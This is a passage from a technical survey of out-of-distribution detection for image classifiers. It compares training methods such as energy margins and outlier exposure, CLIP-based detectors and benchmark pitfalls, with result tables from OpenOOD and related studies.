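The first penalty applies to training images with an energy above m_in, and the second to outliers with an energy below m_out, so m_in must be less than m_out for the penalties to create a gap. The main text of the paper lists candidates from −3 to −7 for m_in and from −15 to −27 for m_out. These ranges are swapped. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, a training image and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without any penalty. The appendix gives the best values as m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both. The energy score is the negative of the energy, so a CIFAR-10 training image should score at least 23 and an outlier at most 5.

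Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet with each loss, using 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, as the outliers. The figures are FPR95, averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy score, ordinary training | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.53% | 58.1% |
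| Energy margins | 3.32% | 47.6% |

Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is far larger than that of any post-hoc score on the same network, but the outliers were a favourable choice. They came from the same web collection as CIFAR's images, so they matched those images closely in style, although Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the outliers. The collection's creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures.

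### What these losses teach the network

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive a simple optimum for the energy-margin loss. Let q(x) be the probability that an image x, drawn from either the training set or the outlier set, came from the training set.

1. Since a shift common to all the logits changes only the energy, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the classification loss and the energy penalty separately.
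2. The average penalty for images like x is q·max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − q)·max(0, m_out − E)².
3. Between the margins, the derivative of this with respect to E is 2[q(E − m_in) + (1 − q)(E − m_out)]. It is zero at E = q·m_in + (1 − q)·m_out.
4. The energy score is therefore −E = q(m_out − m_in) − m_out. With the CIFAR-10 margins, this is 5 + 18q.

The score is an increasing function of q alone, so it ranks images exactly as an ideal binary classifier for "training set or outlier set" would. After this fine-tuning, the energy score estimates a ratio of two densities, as a detector should. But the denominator is the density of the outliers used in training, and the images that arrive later may be quite different from those outliers. The proof also applies to an ideal limit, which a real network trained on finite data only approaches.

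Outlier exposure leads to a different score. At its optimum, the probability of class k is

q(x)·p(k | x, ID) + (1 − q(x))/K,

a blend of the correct class probabilities and an even split. An image with q = 0.5 that would certainly be a dog if it were familiar gets a confidence of 55% with ten classes. Familiar but ambiguous images pose a problem here. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the right answer for a photograph of that side is an even split. If the outliers are poker chips, the right answer for them is an even split too, and the common side of a coin becomes indistinguishable from a poker chip. A binary classifier would separate them easily.

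To compare the methods in practice, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them on the same outliers, from the photograph collection OpenImages. The known classes were those of CIFAR-10, and the figures are FPR95:

| Method | New OpenImages pictures | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 63.7% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
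| Energy margins | 1.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% |
| Binary classifier sharing the network's layers | 0.04% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| Binary classifier combined with class probabilities | 0.6% | 58.8% | 16.0% |

The seven sets in the last column include CIFAR-100 but not OpenImages. As the theory predicts, the energy margins and the binary classifier behave alike. Both detect new images from the outlier collection almost perfectly but do worse on CIFAR-100 than a classifier trained without outliers. Easy test sets lower the averages considerably, since every method trained on outliers had an FPR95 at or near 0% on a set of resized classroom scenes and on uniform noise. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, FPR95 was 84.6% for outlier exposure and 92.8% for the energy margins, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training. The energy margins also lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%.

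Irrelevant differences between the in-distribution and outlier images can also spoil the training. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that if the two sets had been resized by different methods, the network learned to detect the resizing, so it separated the training sets perfectly but failed on everything else.

A network trained to reject some outliers may not reject others that look different. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "none of these" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

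They also measured a drawback of outlier exposure that ordinary OOD tests miss. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the usual way and one with outlier exposure on a set of 597 other classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on MNIST digits, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the known classes. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unusual pictures evidently makes it worse at recognising a familiar object in an unusual picture. This could outweigh the gain in detection for a system that encounters fog or a new camera more often than a new kind of object.

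### LogitNorm

Some training methods need no outliers. One is LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022. Once a network classifies an image correctly, scaling up its logits lowers the ordinary loss, even though the network has learned nothing new about the image. LogitNorm prevents this by computing the loss from z/(τ‖z‖), the logits divided by their length and by a fixed temperature τ, so training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. With τ = 1, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 49%, and so do logits five times as large.

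The method assumes that growing logits are a main cause of overconfidence on unfamiliar images. It can't help when a new object produces logits in the same direction as a known class. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea one layer earlier by normalising the features during training. Both methods require a new training run, so an operator who receives an already trained classifier can't use them.

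### Detectors built on image-text models

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. It turns an image into one vector and a phrase into another, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the image and phrase match. It needs no training on the known classes, so the user's list of class names alone defines what is in-distribution.

The standard detector for such models, maximum concept matching, treats the cosines as logits and uses the largest softmax probability as its score. Like the MSP score, this score doesn't change when the cosines for all the class names fall by the same amount. In the 2025 test on CLIP, LogitGap beat the softmax score by only two points of AUROC.

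Distances also work on CLIP's image vectors if labelled images of the known classes are available. Ren and colleagues used the relative Mahalanobis distance on these vectors, without further training, to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 91.2%, compared with 83.6% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 89.7% for a network trained specifically on CIFAR-10.

NegLabel (2024) also uses text to detect unfamiliar inputs. It adds thousands of words that are far in meaning from the class names, then measures how much of the softmax probability stays on the class names. A picture of a kettle shown to a dog-breed detector can then match "kettle" instead of the closest breed. The method resembles outlier exposure, with words as the outliers, and assumes that one of the added words fits the new object.

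For these models, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it fits none of the labels on the user's list, even if the training data contained similar images. CLIP's training data almost certainly included kettles, and the kettle is OOD only because the user left it off the list. If the user adds the word, the same picture becomes in-distribution, with no change to the model. Zhang and colleagues' definition still applies, but its reference distribution has to be the images that fit the list, not the web data used to train the model.

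Pretraining on web data makes good test results harder to interpret. For methods that train on outliers, Zhang and colleagues require that the outlier classes and the test classes don't overlap, because an overlap turns detection into ordinary supervised classification. Nobody can enforce that rule on a model pretrained on the web, where pictures of nearly every test class appear with captions that name them. A high AUROC may therefore mean that the model already recognises the "unknown" objects. It is weaker evidence about objects that were absent from the web data, such as a product designed after the model was trained.

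## How detectors are tested and how tests can mislead

Most researchers test detectors the same way. They choose one dataset as in-distribution (ID), train a classifier on it, and use other datasets with different classes as the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The detector's score must separate these inputs from ID test images. A good test result may not carry over to new objects for several reasons, one of which is pretraining on web data.

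The test is easy to set up because an image's source dataset determines whether it counts as ID or OOD, so nobody has to inspect the images. But two datasets can differ in style or file processing as well as in classes, and some of the same objects can appear in both.

The choice of datasets matters too. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in the datasets they used. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, complained that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Version 1.5 has four standard set-ups:

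| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other OpenImage-O images |
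| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other OpenImage-O images |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. NINCO has only 5,879 images, but the two sets count equally because Zhang and colleagues average AUROC over the datasets in each group. They train each network three times and report the average for the three smaller set-ups, but use networks already trained by others for the full ImageNet.

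The first version's ImageNet far-OOD group consisted of Textures, MNIST and house numbers. Version 1.5's far-OOD group includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, so group averages from the two versions are not comparable.

### Known objects in the OOD sets

A dataset's pictures can show known objects even when its labels match no known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. Some sets contained whole classes that overlapped with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" with "hay". In others the known object was incidental, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife or a zebra in the texture class "striped".

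Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, later measured how much these images affect results. They used EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and took the best of 21 detectors on each full set and on the images that remained after cleaning:

| OOD set | Share showing an ImageNet class | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
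| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Across the eleven sets compared, the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned samples are small, at 151 to 383 images each, but the figure fell every time. OpenOOD v1.5 still uses SSB-hard and Textures.

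Contamination also changes which detectors look good. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer identified the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted its high confidence as a mistake. A ResNet-50 classified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted its answer as a success. When they removed such images from Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, which showed that the contaminated set had understated the Mahalanobis distance's lead over MSP.

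A low FPR95 on a contaminated set can mean that the detector rejects too many images of known objects. If a detector treated the Places images that show known objects like any other familiar images, it would accept 95% of them, and its FPR95 would be at least 57%. ReAct's original result on this set was 33.9%. Even if every image that ReAct accepted showed a known object, it must have rejected about two in five of the images that did, and the test counted those rejections as correct. This reasoning depends on Bitterwolf and colleagues' strict rule that an image is ID if a known object appears anywhere in it. Some users may not mind if a detector ignores a small object in the background.

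The NINCO test set, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", covers 64 classes, and all its images were inspected by hand. It excludes images where an object from an ImageNet class is even partly visible, or where the inspectors could not decide. It also leaves out borderline classes such as the Sumatran orangutan, which is a different species from the one ImageNet names, but "orangutan" is also one of the keywords for that ImageNet class.

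They added 17 "unit tests" of simple synthetic images, such as plain black, white or grey images and several kinds of noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. On a ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. Across 26 networks, ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21. Scores based on the angle between feature vectors did much better. This fits Müller and Hein's later finding that short feature vectors make blank images look familiar, since an angle does not depend on length. The weakness matters in practice because a covered or broken camera could easily produce a black image, and the usual OOD datasets of natural photographs do not reveal it.

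### Resizing artefacts and selected images

Researchers often shrink photographs to the size of CIFAR images before using them as OOD inputs. *CSI* (2020) found that the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet released with ODIN contained artefacts from incorrect resizing. A detector can pick up these artefacts from simple pixel statistics, so it can succeed on these sets without responding to the objects in the images. The paper introduced corrected versions of both sets.

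Results on the faulty sets had already helped to establish several methods. ODIN's original tests used both sets, and the energy score's original tests used the resized LSUN scenes. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves both sets out, but Zhang and colleagues noted that PyTorch-OOD, another library for testing detectors, still included them in 2023.

ImageNet-O has the opposite bias. It contains images selected because a ResNet-50 was highly confident on them, so MSP fails to detect them on that network. Any detector that makes different mistakes from MSP therefore tends to look better than it would on an unselected sample. Zhang and colleagues also exclude this set.

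### Tuning on the images to be detected

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as ReAct's limit, and some early methods, including ODIN, were tuned using images from the test datasets. To prevent this, OpenOOD v1.5 tunes each detector on separate ID and OOD validation images and keeps the settings with the highest AUROC. The OOD validation images come from classes absent from the OOD test sets.

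This removes the direct leak, but the validation images still come from the same collections as some of the test images (TinyImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet). This matters because Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the choice of tuning set can change the ranking of detectors.

Their alternative uses only the classifier's own training data:

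1. Set aside M of the known classes at random and train a copy of the network on the rest. The classes set aside are now unfamiliar to that copy.
2. Repeat this with several random choices of classes.
3. Find the detector settings that give the best average AUROC over all the copies.
4. Do the same for several values of M, and choose among the results using freshly drawn samples.
5. Apply the chosen settings to the original network, which knows all the classes.

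The table compares AUROCs from this procedure with those from OpenOOD's tuning, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. VRA and PLF reshape activations as ReAct does, but with more settings.

| Detector | Settings | Near-OOD, OpenOOD tuning | Near-OOD, held-out classes | Far-OOD, OpenOOD tuning | Far-OOD, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 77.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 78.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
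| KNN | 1 | 71.1% | 71.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| VRA | 3 | 77.8% | 75.3% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
| PLF | 7 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

Detectors with one setting lose little. On far-OOD images, OpenOOD's tuning is better for all five detectors, and by more than three points for VRA and PLF. Part of that advantage may come from tuning on OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets. The two procedures are about even on near-OOD images, which the classes held out from ImageNet resemble more closely.

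Tuning on random noise, as Sun and colleagues did for ReAct, also needs no OOD dataset but is less dependable than tuning on held-out classes. It worked well for ReAct on the ImageNet ResNet-50. But on a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, ReAct's AUROC was 69.8% when tuned on noise and 78.2% when tuned on held-out classes. Holding out classes does require more training, however, and Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet.

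### Known classes that look different

The standard test takes its ID images from the same dataset as the training images, so it doesn't measure whether a detector accepts known objects in an unfamiliar style. Suppose the ID images are photographs, and a detector gives every photograph a high score and every drawing a low one, regardless of the object. Its AUROC is 100% when the OOD set consists of drawings of new classes, but 50% when it consists of photographs of new classes. If drawings of known classes replace half of the ID images, the AUROC against those OOD photographs falls to 25%.

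Full-spectrum testing makes this kind of change to the ID side. Zhang and colleagues add three sets of images to ImageNet's own test images and count them all as ID:

- ImageNet-C, photographs with artificial damage such as blur, from which they sample 10,000 images across 15 kinds of damage and five levels of severity;
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles;
- ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same thousand classes.

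The OOD sets stay the same. These AUROCs are for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and include an ASH result from *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class.

| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
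| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 60.5% | 95.7% | 86.8% |

Most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC on near-OOD images, where ASH no longer outperformed MSP. MOS, which trains the classifier on a two-level hierarchy of classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the ordinary test images to 54.4% on the combined ID images. Flagging a blurred image of a dog lowers a detector's score even when the classifier would have labelled the dog a cat. The lower AUROCs therefore show that detectors confuse altered images with new classes, but they overstate the harm in a system meant to reject wrong answers anyway.

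Better training recovers some of the loss. AugMix, which trains the network on images blended with altered copies of themselves, raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, but raised MSP's only to 63.1%. Lu and colleagues reached 78.2% by adapting CLIP with learned text prompts for the known classes and for unfamiliar content. CLIP with maximum concept matching had reached only 58.1%, so pretraining on the web alone was not enough.

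Researchers can also keep the ID images unchanged and remove unnecessary covariate shift from the OOD images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) does this with hand-picked classes from ImageNet-21K that have no semantic or visual overlap with those in ImageNet-1K. On this set, the improvements claimed for many newer detectors disappeared, and the paper concludes that many of them detect covariate shift more readily than semantic shift.

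### An OOD set from inside ImageNet

Even images from ImageNet-21K may come from slightly different sources than those in the thousand-class dataset. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this difference by searching ImageNet's own validation set for mistakes. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images and assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators independently examined each of these, using a description by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label and the known classes that looked most similar. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and a verdict then required all three to agree.

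They found a known object in 962 of the images and could not decide about another 980. The other 655 showed something identifiable from outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". These 655 images make up Fi-ImageNet-1k, and more than half of them show a close relative of the class in the original label.

The paper treats in-distribution data as the positive class. Among eight supervised classifiers, each combined with 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. This result came from DINOv3-7B, a network pretrained without labels, with a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance that uses normalised features. The lowest FPR95 for EVA02-L was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO.

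The Mahalanobis family did best on six of the eight classifiers. Methods that edit activations or weights were the weakest group, although results varied within it. ASH accepted at least 86% of the images on every classifier, and DICE at least 84%. ReAct accepted 96.9% of them on the ResNet-50, the worst result of all 21 detectors, but came within two points of the best detector on EVA02-L.

The paper also reports an FPR95 below 64.4% for SigLIP2, a model that matches images with text as CLIP does. It reached 51.2% with NegLabel and about 24,600 added names, most of which came from asking GPT-5.4 for close relatives of each ImageNet class. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The model's features can evidently distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but it is difficult to guess in advance which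 names to include.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is deliberately hard, because it contains only objects that ImageNet's original labellers mistook for a known class. Most new objects are easier to recognise as new. ImageNet's training images went through the same labelling process, so they probably contain similar mistakes, and the classifiers may have learned to assign some of these objects to a known class. The images also come from the same source as the training data, so they are in-distribution if OOD is defined by probability distributions, and OOD only in the sense that no available label is right.

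### What a good test needs

Researchers have to check the OOD images one by one and process the ID and OOD images in the same way. The ID images should include altered images of known classes, and the classifier's accuracy on them should be reported next to the detection score. Tuning data should come from a source that supplies none of the test images. The OOD images should range from classes similar to the known ones to blank frames, and researchers should state whether ID or OOD is the positive class.

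The number of images limits how small a difference the test can detect. If a detector's true FPR95 is p, the standard error of a measurement on n OOD images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 64.4% on 655 images, this is 1.9 points, so there are too few images to distinguish DINOv3's 64.4% from EVA02-L's 65.0%. There are more than enough to detect the 48-point gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO.

Results for each class are more useful than an average, because no single mix of OOD images can represent what every system will encounter. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as sea lions and 84% of donuts as bagels. A developer whose classifier will encounter many objects that resemble its known classes can learn more from those two figures than from the average over all 64 OOD classes.

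## The four scores compared under the same conditions

The original papers on MSP, ODIN, the energy score and ReAct used different networks, test images and tuning rules, so their figures can't be compared directly. This table summarises how the scores differ. The last column shows ReAct applied before the energy score, as Sun and colleagues usually did.

| | MSP | ODIN | Energy score | ReAct with energy |
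|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Largest softmax probability | Largest softmax probability at a high temperature, after a small change to the image | All the logits | Penultimate activations, capped at a limit, and the logits they then produce |
| Assumption about novel inputs | Smaller gaps between the top logit and its rivals | A smaller average gap, and a weaker response to the change | Smaller logits overall | A few unusually large activations |
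| Settings besides the threshold | None | Temperature T, step size ε | None, with T fixed at 1 | Limit c |
| Data for the settings | None | Usually a sample of OOD images | None | ID images, plus noise or OOD images to choose the percentile |
| Computation per image | One forward pass | Two forward passes and one backward pass | One forward pass | One forward pass, with the final layer run twice |
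| Novel inputs flagged in the five-input example | D | D | C | B and C |

The last row uses a threshold just below the score of the familiar input A. For ODIN, the row covers only temperature scaling, not input perturbation. None of the four scores flags E as out-of-distribution.

MSP and ReAct flag different inputs, so a system that rejected anything either one flagged would miss only E. It would also reject more of the familiar inputs. If each score alone rejects 5% of them, the two together reject between 5% and 10%.

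ReAct's second run of the final layer takes about 2 million multiplications on an ImageNet ResNet-50, while the whole network takes about 4 billion.

### Results on a common benchmark

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues ran all four scores on the same networks and test images. They used a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and ResNet-18 networks for the smaller sets of classes. These are the AUROCs:

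| Known classes | OOD images | MSP | ODIN | Energy score | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 82.87% | 87.58% | 87.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 87.96% | 91.21% | 90.42% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.34% | 80.27% | 82.50% | 81.87% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.13% | 91.71% | 90.86% | 92.31% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.02% | 74.75% | 75.89% | 77.38% |
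| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.23% | 89.47% | 89.47% | 93.67% |

The only large gains over MSP are on far-OOD images with the full ImageNet, where ODIN and the energy score add 4.2 points and ReAct adds 8.4. MSP ranks an OOD image above an ID image in 14.8% of pairs there, compared with 6.3% for ReAct. On near-OOD images with the same network, ReAct gains 1.4 points and the other two do slightly worse than MSP. On near-OOD images with CIFAR-10 or the 200 ImageNet classes, all three do worse than MSP. ODIN does worst, trailing MSP by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10.

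CIFAR-100 falls between these cases. AUROC on its far-OOD images rises from 77.8% for MSP to 79.3% for ODIN, 79.8% for the energy score and 80.4% for ReAct. On near-OOD images, the energy score leads MSP by only 0.6 points.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to show which score is better. With CIFAR-10, ReAct's AUROC on far-OOD images had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over three training runs, which is larger than the gap between ReAct and either MSP or the energy score. The figures for the full ImageNet come from a single network, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

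Tuning on OpenImage-O images may explain a small part of ReAct's far-OOD lead on ImageNet, but ReAct kept most of that lead when Mondal and colleagues tuned it on held-out classes instead. AUROC may also understate the energy score's benefit at a single threshold, as it did in the original CIFAR-10 tests.

Two even simpler scores did well in the same benchmark. MSP with a temperature fitted on ID data reached 77.1% on near-OOD images with the full ImageNet, almost as high as ReAct, and 87.6% on far-OOD images. Maximum logit reached 76.5% and 89.6%, slightly above the energy score on both. Combining all the logits, as the energy score does, seems to have given no advantage over using the largest one on this network.

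### The effect of the training recipe

Changing how the network is trained can matter as much as changing the score. Training with AugMix raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0% to 77.5%. ReAct achieved about the same gain without retraining, and combining it with AugMix gave 79.9%. On far-OOD images, however, AugMix raised MSP's AUROC only to 86.7% and left ReAct's at 93.7%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training images lead a network to rely on features that really belong to a class. A network that relies on incidental features, such as fine pixel patterns, may respond strongly to a novel image that shares them.

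Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied the effect of training on a much larger scale. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks that others had trained on ImageNet, so the architecture and the known classes were the same throughout. One had the standard training, and the others fell into five groups:

- 22 used different kinds of image augmentation;
- 15 came from adversarial training, which shows the network images altered to fool it, although one of these used alterations of size zero;
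- 10 used newer recipes designed for high accuracy;
- 7 began with contrastive or self-supervised learning, which trains a network to give related images similar features;
- 1 had random filters that stayed fixed during training.

They tested 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD sets, which included the usual near-OOD and far-OOD images, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the synthetic "unit tests" from NINCO. They tuned the detectors separately for each network on ID and OOD validation images. For ReAct they tried six percentiles between 70 and 99, so an activation limit carried over from a different network can't explain its failures.

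Across the whole collection, accuracy was almost unrelated to detection performance. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures rank the networks in the same order. The correlation was 0.38 among networks no more accurate than the standard network (76.2%) and −0.08 among the more accurate ones.

Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.08 is a very weak relation. The rise also comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, so it may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy itself. Individual networks make the point more clearly. The AUROCs here are averages over all the detectors and OOD sets:

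| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest alterations of one type | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial, alterations of size zero | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| A1 recipe | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| A1h recipe | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, had the second-lowest average AUROC. The AugMix network had the highest, although it was also more accurate than the standard network. The A1 and A1h networks were almost equally accurate but differed by nine points in AUROC. Developers can therefore learn little from a network's accuracy about how well a detector will work on it.

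### Why newer recipes hurt some scores

Krumpl and colleagues looked more closely at three training recipes. MixUp trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and splits the label between the two images. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 100%. All these targets discourage very confident predictions, so training is less likely to make the network produce one very large logit.

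The features changed accordingly. Compared with the standard network, the feature vectors were shorter and varied less from image to image. With TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero rose more than a hundredfold. The largest logits of ID and OOD images also overlapped more. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, FPR95 changed as follows:

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
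| Standard | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The tests used OpenOOD's code, so these figures probably treat OOD as the positive class. ReAct clearly outperforms maximum logit on the standard network but does worse on the TorchVision 2 network. Its cap on activations helps only when a few large activations distinguish novel images, and the new training recipes weaken that pattern.

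In an analysis of variance, the particular combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%. Without the near-OOD sets, which were hard for nearly every detector, the combination's share rose to about a third. Adversarial training is much more common in this collection of networks than in ordinary use, and the combination's share might well be smaller in a collection of more similar networks.

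The average ranks show the same dependence. SCALE had the best average rank, but it was only 5.2 out of 21, so other detectors often beat it. SCALE and ReAct did especially well on the standard network, but their results varied widely on the others. MSP's average rank was worse. GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers with those of the training images, came second, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the standard network.

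GRAM's success is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had measured its AUROC on ImageNet at only 61.7% for near-OOD images and 79.7% for far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation closer to the original method, and their OOD sets included simpler images. A detector's ranking can evidently depend on its implementation as well as on the network.

### How classification errors affect the comparison

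The same study also helps to explain why MSP often loses on AUROC. The tests measured how well each score separated OOD images from the ID images that a network classified correctly, and separately from those it got wrong. KNN, the nearest-neighbour detector, is included for comparison:

| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
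| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

MSP is the best of the three at separating correctly classified images from novel ones. It does worse overall because it gives low scores to misclassified images. If a network classifies 76% of ID images correctly, MSP's overall AUROC is 0.76 × 90.7% + 0.24 × 67.7%, or 85.2%, while KNN's is 87.9%. GRAM does not help detect misclassified images.

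Other detectors in the study also did better on correctly classified images than on misclassified ones, but the gap was largest for those that use only the classifier's outputs. On networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, however, the detectors separated correctly classified and misclassified ID images from OOD images about equally well.

### Other architectures and altered images

Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, had no clear advantage over a ResNet-50 in detection, although they were about five points more accurate on ImageNet. ReAct did much worse on both transformers than on the ResNet-50. The 2026 tests by Gursoy and Mansard and by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, had largely consistent results.

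Activations that can be negative are one cause, and training may be another. Developers commonly train vision transformers with MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing, the same techniques that harmed ReAct on a ResNet-50. A test that compares an older convolutional network with a modern transformer changes both the activations and the training.

Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 networks, each trained only on ImageNet but in a different way. Higher accuracy again did not improve detection. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics still worked fairly well, while those that edit activations did much worse. Four networks are too few to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training.

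Pretraining had a clearer benefit. Zhang and colleagues used MSP and maximum logit to compare three networks of the same size: an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned its features from a large collection of unlabelled images. DINOv2 with a linear classifier on top beat the ordinary network on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. The pretraining images may have included some of the test objects, as with other pretrained models.

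How well a detector handles adversarial images also depends on the network. Gursoy and Mansard tested detectors on ID images altered by ten attacks designed to mislead the classifier but not the detector. Several strong detectors fell close to chance on at least one of four networks, though not all on the same one.

The paper's own method, TriScore, combines three measurements: a version of the energy score, an estimate of how easily a small change in the features would alter the prediction, and the change in the class probabilities when the image is flipped or cropped. It had a higher average AUROC than all 15 existing detectors on each network, and the best result in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network. The improvement requires extra computation, since TriScore runs the network on three versions of every image and needs a partial backward pass for each.

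### Classifiers that learn new classes over time

In the tests so far, the list of known classes stays the same. In continual learning, a classifier learns its classes in successive groups, called tasks, and may have to do so without keeping the earlier images. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested MSP and the energy score in this setting in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*. They froze the main weights of a ViT-B/16 and trained only the final layer and a small set of extra inputs called prompts.

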